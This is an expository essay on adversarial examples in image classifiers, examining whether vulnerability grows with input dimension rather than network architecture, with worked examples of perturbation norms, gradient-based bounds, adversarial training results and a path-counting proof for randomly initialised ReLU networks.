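# Adversarial vulnerability, input dimension and network architecture

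## The claim and the terms it needs

A neural network that classifies images takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each category it can recognise. Changes to those values that are too small for a person to notice can move the top score from the right category to a wrong one. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. The changes have to be deliberate, since random changes of the same size rarely have any effect. In a well-known case from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda by at most 0.007 per value, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet, a leading classifier at the time, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

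Five years later, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) argued in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that a network's vulnerability to such changes depends on the number of values in its input and hardly at all on its architecture. They proved that, for a wide class of networks with random starting weights, sensitivity to the worst small perturbation grows as the square root of the number of input values. A colour picture 256 pixels on a side holds 64 times as many values as one 32 pixels on a side, so the rule predicts eight times the sensitivity for any network in this class. Their experiments suggested that sensitivity still grows with image size after training.

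The authors called the independence from network architecture surprising. Many people had hoped that better architectures would cure the problem. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explored "network topology" as one remedy and speculated that human vision is robust because of the hierarchies and recursions in the brain's wiring. Their trials on handwritten digits gave the idea little support. They attacked four small networks: two fully connected, one built on an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input) and one convolutional. All four needed a similar average distortion, between 0.084 and 0.098 on the paper's scale, before they misclassified nearly every digit. Placing a denoising network in front of the classifier undid at least 90% of the existing attacks, but new attacks on the combined network succeeded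 with about half the original distortion. A training penalty on each layer's sensitivity raised the required distortion to between 0.102 and 0.107. The results fit the later claim, though four small networks tested on one easy data set are weak evidence.

### Terms

The example throughout is a cat photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten categories. The photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which here run from 0 to 1. The *input dimension*, written *d*, is the number of these values, so *d* is 3,072 for this photograph.

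A perturbation of the cat picture is a list of 3,072 changes, and a norm measures the size of that list as a single number. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changes every value by 0.004, the $\ell_\infty$ norm is 0.004 and the $\ell_2$ norm is about 0.22. Changing a single value by 0.22 gives the same $\ell_2$ norm but an $\ell_\infty$ norm about 55 times larger. The *perturbation budget*, $\epsilon$, is the largest norm the attacker may use. A budget of 0.004 in $\ell_\infty$ permits the small change to every value but not the large change to one, while a budget of 0.25 in $\ell_2$ permits both, so a budget has to be stated with its norm. Goodfellow and colleagues justified their choice of $\ell_\infty$ by the precision of the camera or file. An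 8-bit image discards any difference below 1/255 of the range, and they argued that a sensible classifier should not respond to such differences.

The loss measures how badly the network's scores fit the correct label. The *input gradient* consists of the derivatives of the loss with respect to each input value, so for the cat picture it has 3,072 entries. An entry of −2 for one red value means raising that value by 0.004 lowers the loss by about 0.008. An attacker who wants to raise the loss therefore lowers that value.

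*Architecture* covers a network's layers, connections, activation functions and widths, but not its weights. A network that connects all 3,072 values of the cat picture to every neuron in its first layer has a different architecture from one that slides a small filter across the picture. Two copies of the filter network with different weights have the same architecture. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use "topology" more narrowly, to mean only the pattern of connections.

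*Standard training* adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the cat picture and the other training pictures, all unaltered. *Adversarial training* first computes a damaging perturbation of the cat picture against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture, which keeps the label "cat". Many versions also train on the unaltered picture. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test pictures that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. If a network classifies 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly and an attacker then flips 600 of those, robust accuracy is 30%. This figure is always an upper estimate, because a better attack may flip more.

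The training method can have a large effect on a network's vulnerability. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network on handwritten digits with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.25, a visible change that leaves the digits easy for people to read. After standard training, the network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. After adversarial training, the same kind of network misclassified 17.9%. They used a quick one-step attack, so the second figure somewhat understates the network's vulnerability.

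### The linear argument

Before 2014 the usual suspects were the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks and overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues argued for nearly the opposite, starting from a single neuron that multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ does the most damage by moving every input by the full $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every term then pushes the sum the same way, and the output shifts by

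$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, d,$$

where *m* is the average absolute weight. The $\ell_\infty$ size of the perturbation stays at $\epsilon$ however many inputs there are, but the shift grows with every input added. With *m* fixed, vulnerability grows in proportion to *d*.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues objected that *m* does not stay fixed. Designers set the variance of the starting weights in inverse proportion to the number of inputs, because otherwise the signal would grow or shrink from layer to layer. The magnitude of a typical weight therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the sum of *d* such magnitudes grows as $d/\sqrt{d} = \sqrt{d}$.

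Suppose the weights are normally distributed with variance 1/*d*, the inputs are rescaled to a typical size of 1, so that the neuron's ordinary output is also about 1 in size, and $\epsilon$ is 0.004 in the same units. With 3,072 inputs, the absolute weights add up to about 44, and the worst perturbation shifts the output by 0.18. With 196,608 inputs, the count for a colour picture 256 pixels on a side, they add up to about 354 and the shift is 1.4, which is larger than the ordinary output. Multiplying the number of inputs by 64 therefore multiplies the shift by 8. A perturbation with random signs, instead of signs matched to the weights, would shift the output by only about 0.004 in either case, because the terms mostly cancel.

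Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that deep networks behave much like single neurons, because designers favour nearly linear components, which are easier to train. They replaced the weights in the argument with the input gradient and moved each input value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of that gradient's sign. This "fast gradient sign method" takes one gradient computation per image. At a budget of 0.25 on handwritten digits, it produced 99.9% error in a purely linear classifier, compared with 89.4% in the deep network, so the problem can arise without depth or nonlinearity.

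The linear picture is not literally true of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it by tracing the straight line from an image to its fast-gradient adversarial example. The line crossed many separate linear pieces of the network's function, more than lines in random directions did. The network is therefore not exactly linear around each image, but this matters less for the square-root claim, which needs only that the gradient at the image predict roughly how far the loss will rise. A function with many small bends can meet that requirement if its slope changes little from piece to piece.

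### Four readings of the claim

The claim that vulnerability depends on dimension and not on architecture can mean at least four things, and the evidence differs for each.

The theorem concerns networks with random starting weights, made of fully connected and convolutional layers, whose neurons output zero when their summed input is negative. Before training, the size of the input gradient in these networks does not depend on the wiring. The authors state that their assumptions about the weights "do not hold after training". Nobody deploys an untrained network, so the theorem's practical interest depends on how much of it still holds for trained networks.

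A looser reading is that every standard architecture has adversarial examples. Gu and Rigazio thought this was true almost by definition, since enough added noise will change any classifier's output, and they thought the real question was how much noise is needed. Goodfellow and colleagues found a partial exception in radial basis function networks, which give a confident score only to inputs near a stored reference point. One such network still misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Few people use these networks because they generalise poorly. Even if two architectures both have adversarial examples, one may require a perturbation ten times larger than the other.

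For someone choosing a network, it matters whether architecture changes the required perturbation less than dimension does after standard training. The main experiment of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues on image size cannot answer this, because they trained networks with very similar architectures at each size. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images by copying pixels and found that vulnerability rose with $\sqrt{d}$. This is good evidence about the effect of dimension, but it does not show that architecture is unimportant.

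The same comparison after adversarial training is a separate question, and even the effect of dimension is less certain there. In that experiment, as adversarial training became stronger, vulnerability grew more slowly with image size and eventually stopped growing with it.

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) varied both factors by shrinking the same images to several sizes between 64 and 400 pixels on a side, a 39-fold range in *d*, and training four architectures at each size. For each network, they found the mean squared change per input value at which an attack succeeds on 90% of the images the network had classified correctly. The table gives ratios calculated from their results on two data sets: Food-30, photographs of 30 kinds of dish, and ResynthDB, synthetic images that the network must trace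 to one of ten image generators.

| Data set and training | Fall in the required change from 64 to 400 pixels, across the four architectures | Gap between the most and least robust architecture at a single size |
|---|---|---|
| Food-30, standard | 7 to 28 times | 2 to 4 times |
| Food-30, adversarial | 5 to 14 times | 33 to 48 times |
| ResynthDB, standard | 8 to 132 times | 6 to 28 times |
| ResynthDB, adversarial | 23 to 342 times | 3 to 7 times |

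After standard training on food photographs, image size matters more than architecture, which is consistent with the claim. After adversarial training on the same photographs, architecture matters more. On the synthetic images, size matters more under both kinds of training, though the two ranges overlap after standard training.

The four networks differ in more than architecture. One is built on CLIP, an image encoder trained on other data, and it rescales every picture to 224 pixels. Without that network, the gap on Food-30 after adversarial training is still a factor of 8 to 21, which is at least comparable to the effect of size.

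Evidence for one reading of the claim is therefore not evidence for another. A proof about random weights does not establish how training will change them, and a proof that adversarial examples exist everywhere does not establish how large the perturbations are. A ranking of causes found after standard training can reverse under a different training method.

Other researchers attribute the vulnerability to causes other than the number of inputs to a typical network. Some point to the geometry of the data. If the images of each class spread widely enough through a high-dimensional space, nearly all of them lie close to a boundary, whatever the classifier. Others point to the training rule. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that deep networks can represent functions that resist perturbation, but that standard training does not select for them. A third group of results points to network design,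 since particular layers, activations and network families change robustness substantially. In 2026 Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues still considered it an open question whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data or the properties of the networks.

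## How gradient size and the perturbation budget set vulnerability

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to the classifier rather than the images, so they estimate it from the classifier alone, using the input gradient. The damage that a gradient of a given size permits depends on the norm used to limit the attacker's perturbation.

### The first-order rule

Let $g$ be the input gradient at a picture and $\delta$ the perturbation. For a small enough perturbation, the loss changes by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, because each input value contributes its change times its slope. The attacker looks for the largest sum that the budget permits.

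Suppose an image has only three values, the loss gradient is (3, −4, 0) and the attacker has a budget of 0.01. An $\ell_\infty$ budget lets the attacker change every value by 0.01, so the attacker raises the first value and lowers the second by the full amount. The loss rises by 0.01 × (3 + 4) = 0.07. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so the attacker changes values more where the gradient is larger. The best perturbation points along the gradient, adding 0.006 to the first value and subtracting 0.008 from the second. The loss rises by 0.05, which is the budget times the gradient's Euclidean length of 5. An $\ell_1$ budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, so the attacker changes only the second value, where the gradient is largest in magnitude, and the loss rises by 0.04.

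In general,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i \delta_i = \epsilon\,\|g\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The $\ell_q$ norm is the dual of the $\ell_p$ norm. The dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$, and $\ell_2$ is its own dual. The right-hand side is the first-order vulnerability. The formula is standard, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, uses it to explain why adversarial examples are more than numerical accidents.

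The choice of norm matters more as images get larger. If all *d* entries of the gradient have similar magnitudes, its $\ell_1$ norm is about $\sqrt{d}$ times its $\ell_2$ norm. That ratio is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 443 for a 256×256 colour image.

### How the budget should grow with the picture

Comparing vulnerability across picture sizes requires a decision about which budgets count as equal. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues hold the change per value constant. A perturbation that changes each of *d* values by $\epsilon_\infty$ has an $\ell_p$ norm of $\epsilon_\infty d^{1/p}$, so they set

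$$\epsilon_p = \epsilon_\infty\, d^{1/p}.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ budget then stays the same for every input dimension $d$, while the $\ell_2$ budget grows as $\sqrt{d}$. If a typical gradient entry has magnitude $|g|$, the gradient's dual norm is about $d^{1/q}|g|$. Multiplying this by the budget gives about $\epsilon_\infty d\,|g|$ for any $p$, so the scaling does not depend on the norm. Vulnerability therefore stays constant as $d$ grows only if the typical entry shrinks as fast as $1/d$.

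In the single neuron from the linear argument, the weights shrink only as $1/\sqrt{d}$. Their $\ell_1$ norm is therefore about $0.8\sqrt{d}$, while their $\ell_2$ norm stays near 1 for any $d$. The table gives the largest possible shift in the neuron's output when each input value can change by 1/255, and when the $\ell_2$ budget is held at its value for the small picture.

| Budget | Shift at *d* = 3,072 | Shift at *d* = 196,608 |
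|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ of 1/255 at both sizes | 0.17 | 1.39 |
| $\ell_2$ growing as $\sqrt{d}$, from 0.22 to 1.74 | 0.22 | 1.74 |
| $\ell_2$ fixed at 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The shift grows by a factor of 8 under either norm if the change per value is constant, but it does not grow if the $\ell_2$ budget is fixed. The claim that vulnerability grows with dimension therefore assumes a budget that holds the change per value constant, and it needs an argument that such a budget is the right one.

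Simon-Gabriel and colleagues propose scaling the perturbation budget to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant, where the ratio is the $\ell_2$ norm of the image divided by that of the perturbation. The average squared pixel value of a natural photograph hardly depends on its resolution, so the image's norm grows as $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension, and the perturbation's norm must grow at the same rate. They chose this ratio because it corresponds to a physical ratio of power, which they think the eye responds to.

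Enlarging a picture by copying pixels gives a simpler argument for the same convention. Suppose each pixel of the cat photograph becomes a block of 8 by 8 identical pixels, and the perturbation is enlarged in the same way. Shown at the same physical size, the large altered picture looks identical to the small one. The largest change to any value is also the same, but the perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm is 8 times larger, so a fixed $\ell_2$ budget could rule out the change on the large picture while allowing it on the small one. A fixed budget would also make some classifiers look more robust. If a network averages each block back to one pixel and then applies the original classifier, it makes the same decisions as the original, yet an attacker would need 8 times the $\ell_2$ norm to fool it. Small perturbations can also be lost when the picture is stored. An $\ell_2$ norm of 0.22 spread over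 196,608 values comes to about an eighth of one step per value in an 8-bit file, and rounding would erase most of it.

A fixed $\ell_2$ budget is the fair one if each input value carries independent random noise, as a sensor reading does, and an inspector knows which pattern the attacker may have added. How reliably the inspector can detect the pattern then depends on its $\ell_2$ norm relative to the noise, so a change of 1/255 per value is 8 times easier to detect when there are 64 times as many values. This does not describe people looking at photographs, who do not know the pattern. However, neither convention accounts for the fact that their eyes respond differently to coarse and fine patterns. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledged this, said that they wanted only orders of magnitude, and described finding a norm that reflects human perception as a separate project. For photographs,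 the copying argument is the strongest available, and it favours a constant change per value.

The choice of how to measure a perturbation can reverse a result. In an experiment on food photographs by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, the change per value that an attacker needed after standard training fell as the pictures got larger, but more slowly than the number of values rose. The total squared change therefore grew by a factor of between 1.4 and 5.6 from the smallest to the largest pictures, so the larger pictures were harder to attack as measured by total $\ell_2$ norm.

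### Testing the rule on CIFAR-10

The first-order rule also links adversarial training to an older technique. Suppose a network trains on the average of its loss before and after an attack. To first order, that average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(L + L + \epsilon\|g\|_q\big) = L + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\|g\|_q,$$

so training on perturbed pictures amounts to penalising the dual norm of the gradient. Drucker and LeCun had proposed the $\ell_2$ version in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, found that a gradient penalty protected networks at least as well as the adversarial training of the time, at slightly more than twice the usual training time per batch.

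Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used this link to test the rule. They trained many convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ gradient penalties, one-step adversarial training under both norms, adversarial training with a seven-step attack, and a penalty on the differences between the gradients of the class scores. They varied the strength of each method, then measured every network's vulnerability to an iterated attack of 0.5% of the pixel range. When they plotted vulnerability against the average gradient norm, the networks fell close to a single curve, whatever the training method. Other attacks changed the height of the curve but not its general shape. The gradient penalties also closely matched their adversarial-training counterparts, as the formula above predicts.

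All these networks had the same architecture, with six convolutional layers of 64 channels each followed by one fully connected layer. The experiment is good evidence that gradient size tracks vulnerability when the training method varies, but it cannot show that two different architectures with equal gradients are equally vulnerable.

The experiment also suggested that the choice of norm in training hardly matters, because the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms of the gradients stayed proportional. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) complicate this in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They studied a close variant of adversarial training in networks with one hidden layer and proved that, as the data and the width grow and the budget shrinks at suitable rates, training selects an optimal classifier that balances a small average dual gradient norm against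 low complexity. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks the dual norm is $\ell_1$, which favours gradients with many entries near zero. In their experiments with deeper networks, this sparsity grew with the training budget under $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training but not under $\ell_2$. Sparser gradients have a smaller $\ell_1$ norm relative to their $\ell_2$ norm, so the two norms cannot stay exactly proportional.

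### Margin divided by gradient

Multiplying the weights and biases of a network's last layer by ten makes every score ten times larger but doesn't change the ranking of the categories for any possible picture. The network therefore has exactly the same adversarial examples as before, although its loss gradients change drastically.

With two categories, the size of the loss gradient equals the size of the score gap's gradient times the probability that the network gives to the wrong category. If the correct category leads by 2, that probability is about 0.12. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises the lead to 20 and lowers the probability to about two in a billion, so the loss gradient almost vanishes. On a picture that the network gets wrong by 2, the same multiplication makes the loss gradient about eleven times larger.

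Dividing the margin by the gradient of the score gap removes the effect of scale. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues cite a 2017 theorem by Hein and Andriushchenko, by which any perturbation that changes the decision from category *c* must satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_p \ge \min_{k \ne c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_k(x)}{\max_{y} \|\nabla f_c(y) - \nabla f_k(y)\|_q},$$

where $f_k$ is the score of category *k* and *y* ranges over all inputs within the budget. The lead cannot shrink faster than the steepest slope nearby allows. If the lead is 2 and the $\ell_1$ norm in the denominator never exceeds 100, the attacker must change some value by at least 0.02, or about 5/255. Multiplying the scores by ten changes the numerator and denominator equally.

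The square-root claim therefore also depends on margins. If a network's margins grew as $\sqrt{d}$ along with its gradients, larger images would be no easier to attack. The CIFAR-10 experiment did not need to account for margins, probably because networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data, have scores on broadly similar scales.

*The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) reports that adversarial training left fewer samples with a low average input-gradient norm, which seems to be the opposite of what a gradient penalty should do. This may be because a network after standard training can be so confident on easy images that their loss gradients nearly vanish, however steeply its scores change with the input.

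### Hidden gradients and larger budgets

Vanishing gradients can also make a fragile network look robust, because they leave a gradient-based attack with almost no gradient to use. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports an example from a standard ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on ImageNet. A ten-step gradient attack failed on 0.25% of the images, and the average $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient was 0.03 on those images, compared with 3,021 on the rest. AutoAttack, a stronger suite that includes attacks without gradients, reduced accuracy to 0.00%, so the tiny gradients had apparently stopped the weaker attack without making the network robust on those images.

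Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledged that their approach assumes usable gradients. They noted that in 2018 Athalye and colleagues had approximated the missing gradients and broken the leading defences that relied on hiding them. Another way to check for hidden gradients is to attack the network with perturbations made for other networks. If these do more damage than a direct attack, the direct attack is probably failing because the gradients are hidden, not because the network is robust. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports that direct attacks did considerably more damage to its defence than transferred ones.

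Even a visible gradient describes the loss exactly only for infinitesimal changes. On enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients were on average half as large at the original pictures as at points around them, so the rule underestimated the rise in loss by about a factor of two. The gradient's direction also changes. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) compares the gradient at a picture with the gradients at slightly perturbed copies. For a ResNet-50, the average cosine similarity was about 0.64, or an angle of about 50 degrees. Unlike a one-step attack, an iterated attack can follow these changes in direction. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) therefore measures the size of the gradient separately from the stability of its direction.

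A penalty on the gradient at unperturbed images should therefore protect best against small budgets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer, an image network built on attention instead of convolution, with an $\ell_1$ gradient penalty and compared it with an adversarially trained one. At a budget of 1/255, the penalised network's robust accuracy was 72.0%, 0.4 percentage points below that of the adversarially trained network. The gap was 1.2 points at 2/255 and 4.5 points at 4/255, where the penalised network reached 51.6%. The adversarial training used a budget of 4/255 throughout, which may have narrowed the gaps at smaller budgets.

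The penalty worked better with a smooth activation function. A ResNet-50 trained with it reached 30.0% robust accuracy using GeLU, which is smooth, but only 6.8% using ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and so has a kink at zero. Adversarial training reached 32.6% with GeLU and 31.6% with ReLU. Training with the penalty requires the derivative of a gradient, and the kink makes that derivative unreliable. The adversarially trained network shows that ReLU networks can have small gradients, but this penalty was a poor way to obtain them.

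### Gradient size across architectures

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also measured loss gradients in publicly available ImageNet networks. The table lists robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average $\ell_1$ gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.4% | 0.0% | 3,013 |
| Swin-B, standard | 84.8% | 0.0% | 3,892 |
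| Swin-L, standard | 86.1% | 0.0% | 2,408 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 64.0% | 35.0% | 57 |
| Swin-B, adversarial | 76.9% | 56.2% | 37 |
| Swin-L, adversarial | 78.5% | 59.6% | 34 |

Within each architecture, the adversarially trained network has loss gradients 50 to 100 times smaller than the standard one. Among the adversarially trained networks, smaller gradients also go with higher robust accuracy, but three networks are too few to establish a rule. Differences in clean accuracy could also contribute to this pattern, because images that a network misclassifies tend to have large loss gradients. Among the standard networks, gradient size does not predict robust accuracy at this perturbation budget, because all three fail completely.

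A closer comparison does not fit the single curve from CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained Swin transformer had a slightly larger average gradient than the best penalised one, yet its robust accuracy was higher, at 56.1% against 52.5%. The average covers all pictures, but the adversarially trained model's large gradients were concentrated on those it already misclassified, where they could not lower robust accuracy.

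Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, attacked 6,466 networks that shared an outer structure and a standard training recipe but differed in the operations and connections inside a repeated block. For each network, they computed the overall size of the derivatives of its scores with respect to its inputs. On CIFAR-10, this measure ranked the networks' robustness well at small budgets but not at larger ones. This may be partly because of curvature and partly because large budgets push most standard networks towards zero accuracy, which leaves few real differences to rank.

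Measurements taken before training are even less informative. Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, tried to predict the accuracy of the same 6,466 architectures from 15 quick measures, most of them computed on untrained networks. On CIFAR-10, the most informative single measure explained 84% of the variation in clean accuracy. For robust accuracy against two iterated attacks at 1/255, the best-ranked single measure did no better than guessing the average, and all 15 together explained about 65% of the variation. On a reduced version of ImageNet, though, one measure predicted robust accuracy about as well as clean accuracy. Gradient size was among the 15 measures but was never the most informative, as one would expect if it hardly varies with the wiring before training.

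## Why vulnerability at random initialisation does not depend on the wiring

For a single neuron with random weights, the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient grows as $\sqrt{d}$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the norm grows at the same rate on average in a deep network, regardless of the width of the layers, the number of layers or the sparsity of the connections. Their proof counts the paths along which a change in one input value can reach the output.

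### The theorems and their assumptions

A neuron's *in-degree* is its number of inputs. He initialisation, the usual choice for ReLU networks, draws each weight at random with mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the in-degree of the neuron it feeds. The factor of 2 compensates for the ReLUs, which output zero for about half of the neurons.

The theorems need five assumptions, labelled H1 to H5 in the paper:

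- H1: A ReLU follows every neuron after the input and blocks the signal half of the time, independently of the weights.
- H2: The neurons form layers, and no path from input to output passes through the same layer twice.
- H3: The weights follow He initialisation.
- H4: Weights in different layers are independent of each other.
- H5: Two different weights on connections that leave the same neuron are uncorrelated.

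Theorem 4 concerns fully connected networks that meet these assumptions and use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct category. Each entry of a score's gradient then has a typical size proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the input gradient $g$ of the loss satisfies

$$\|g\|_q \propto d^{\frac{1}{q}-\frac{1}{2}}, \qquad \epsilon_p \|g\|_q \propto \sqrt{d}.$$

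These rates match those for the single neuron, again with a budget that holds the change per value constant. Neither formula includes the number of layers or their widths.

Theorem 5 covers any network in which signals flow from input to output through weighted sums and ReLUs. However the network is wired, the Euclidean length of each score's gradient is independent of *d*, which gives the $\sqrt{d}$ growth for $\ell_2$ attacks. The result for other norms also assumes a symmetry, namely that the collection of in-degrees along the paths to the output is the same whichever input value the paths start from. Corollary 6 applies the theorem to any sequence of convolutional and fully connected layers, including strided convolutions, which move their filter several pixels at a time and so produce a smaller image.

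### Counting paths

Consider a fully connected network with 12 inputs, hidden layers of 5 and 7 neurons, and one output. A small change in one input value can reach the output through any of the 5 neurons and then any of the 7, which makes 35 paths. Each path runs along three weights. If every ReLU on the path lets the signal through, the path multiplies the change by the product of its weights, and if any ReLU blocks it, the path contributes nothing. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to that input value is the sum over all paths,

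$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{p} \omega_p\, \sigma_p,$$

where $\omega_p$ is the product of the weights on path *p*, and $\sigma_p$ is 1 if the path is active and 0 if it is not.

The weights have mean zero, so this sum averages to zero over random draws, and its typical size comes from the average of its square. Squaring a sum of 35 terms produces 35 squares and 1,190 cross-terms, each the product of the terms for two different paths. The cross-terms average to zero because two different paths from the same input value must split at some neuron and continue along different weights. By H5 the product of those two weights averages to zero, and by H4 the weights in the other layers cannot change that, even if the paths meet again later.

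This leaves the 35 squares. Under He initialisation, the average squared weight is 2/12 in the first layer, 2/5 in the second and 2/7 in the third. Each ReLU halves the average, because it blocks the signal half of the time. Each path therefore contributes

$$\frac{1}{12} \times \frac{1}{5} \times \frac{1}{7} = \frac{1}{420},$$

and 35 paths add up to 35/420, or 1/12. The typical size of the derivative is the square root of this, $1/\sqrt{12}$.

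With hidden layers of 50 and 3 neurons instead, there are 150 paths, each contributing 1/(12 × 50 × 3) = 1/1,800, and the total is again 1/12. In general, a hidden layer of *n* neurons multiplies the number of paths by *n*, while He initialisation divides the average squared weight in the following layer by *n*, so every hidden width cancels. Only the number of inputs remains, because having more inputs shrinks the weights of the first layer without adding paths from any one input value.

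The example places a ReLU after the output, as in H1. Real classifiers omit this ReLU, which doubles the answer to 1/6 for both pairs of widths. This constant factor does not affect the growth with *d*.

The loss gradient combines the gradients of all the scores. In a network with several categories, the gradient of the correct category's score enters with a weight of $1 - q_c$ and that of every other score with a weight of $q_k$, where the *q*'s are the probabilities that the network assigns. Gradients of different scores are uncorrelated by the same path argument, so their squares add up, and the average squared entry of the loss gradient is about

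$$\frac{(1-q_c)^2 + \sum_{k \neq c} q_k^2}{d}.$$

If an untrained network gives each of ten categories a probability of 0.1, the numerator is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. The typical entry is then about $0.95/\sqrt{d}$, so the scaling carries over from the scores to the loss almost unchanged.

Smaller starting weights would give smaller gradients, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the signal would then fade too much for a deep network to learn. The weight scale that keeps the signal steady also makes the hidden widths cancel.

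### Other connection patterns

In a fully connected network, every path has the same in-degrees, so the total is the number of paths times the contribution of each. In other networks, some paths may pass through neurons with few inputs and others through neurons with many. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues handle these networks with a random walk that starts at the output and moves backwards. At each neuron, the walk follows one of the incoming connections, all equally likely, and it stops when it reaches an input value.

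The probability that the walk follows a particular path is the product of 1/in-degree over the neurons on the path. This equals the path's average squared contribution to the gradient, because the factor of 2 in each weight's variance cancels the factor of 1/2 from each ReLU. The walk always ends at an input value, so the probabilities of all paths add up to 1. The average squared entries of the gradient therefore also add up to 1, whatever the connection pattern, which is the first part of Theorem 5.

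For example, suppose a network has four inputs and two hidden neurons, A and B. Neuron A receives inputs 1 and 2, neuron B receives all four, and the output receives A and B. The walk goes to A with probability 1/2 and then to input 1 or 2 with equal probability, which gives each of them 1/4. It goes to B with probability 1/2 and then to each of the four inputs with probability 1/4, which adds 1/8 to each. Inputs 1 and 2 therefore have a probability of 3/8 each and inputs 3 and 4 have 1/8 each, for a total of 1.

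The symmetry assumption makes all these shares equal to 1/*d*. Uneven shares reduce the $\ell_1$ norm, but usually only slightly. In the example, the typical sizes of the four entries add up to 1.93, against 2 for equal shares. The reduction is large only if the output hardly depends on most of the input values. A network with no connections from three quarters of the pixels would have half the $\ell_1$ norm, since it is in effect one with a quarter of the inputs.

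Convolutional networks are nearly symmetric. Pixels near the edge of a picture lie under fewer filter positions than pixels in the middle, which makes their shares uneven, but designers can avoid this by wrapping or mirroring the picture at its edges. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also count strided layers as exactly symmetric when the layer's size is a multiple of the stride, but this seems to require that the filter's width also be a multiple of the stride. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers some pixels once and others two or four times. For one such layer, the unevenness lowers the $\ell_1$ norm by only about 3%.

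### How well the assumptions hold

He initialisation satisfies the assumptions about the weights by design. This is true even for convolutional layers, which apply the same filter weights at every position in the image. When two paths separate at a neuron, they continue through different filter entries, which are independent. The paths may share a weight in some later layer, but their product still averages to zero because of the layer where they separated. Ordinary feedforward networks meet the requirement that paths never pass through a layer twice. The requirement also allows connections that skip a layer, as long as they carry random weights of the right size.

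Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that the gradient of a fully connected network at any single input has exactly the distribution it would have if a fair coin decided the state of each hidden neuron. H1 looks false because a neuron's weights determine whether its ReLU blocks the signal, but this dependence does not change the gradient's distribution at a single input.

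The proof flips the sign of every weight into and out of one neuron. If the weight distribution is symmetric around zero, the new weights are exactly as likely as the old ones. Each path through the neuron keeps the same product of weights, because two of its weights have changed sign. But the neuron's weighted input sum changes sign, so the neuron switches on if it was off and off if it was on. Its state is therefore unrelated to the products of the paths through it.

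This argument does not carry over directly to convolutional networks, because one filter determines the states of many neurons at once. For these networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues rely on earlier work by Balduzzi and others, and call the assumption "usually a very good approximation".

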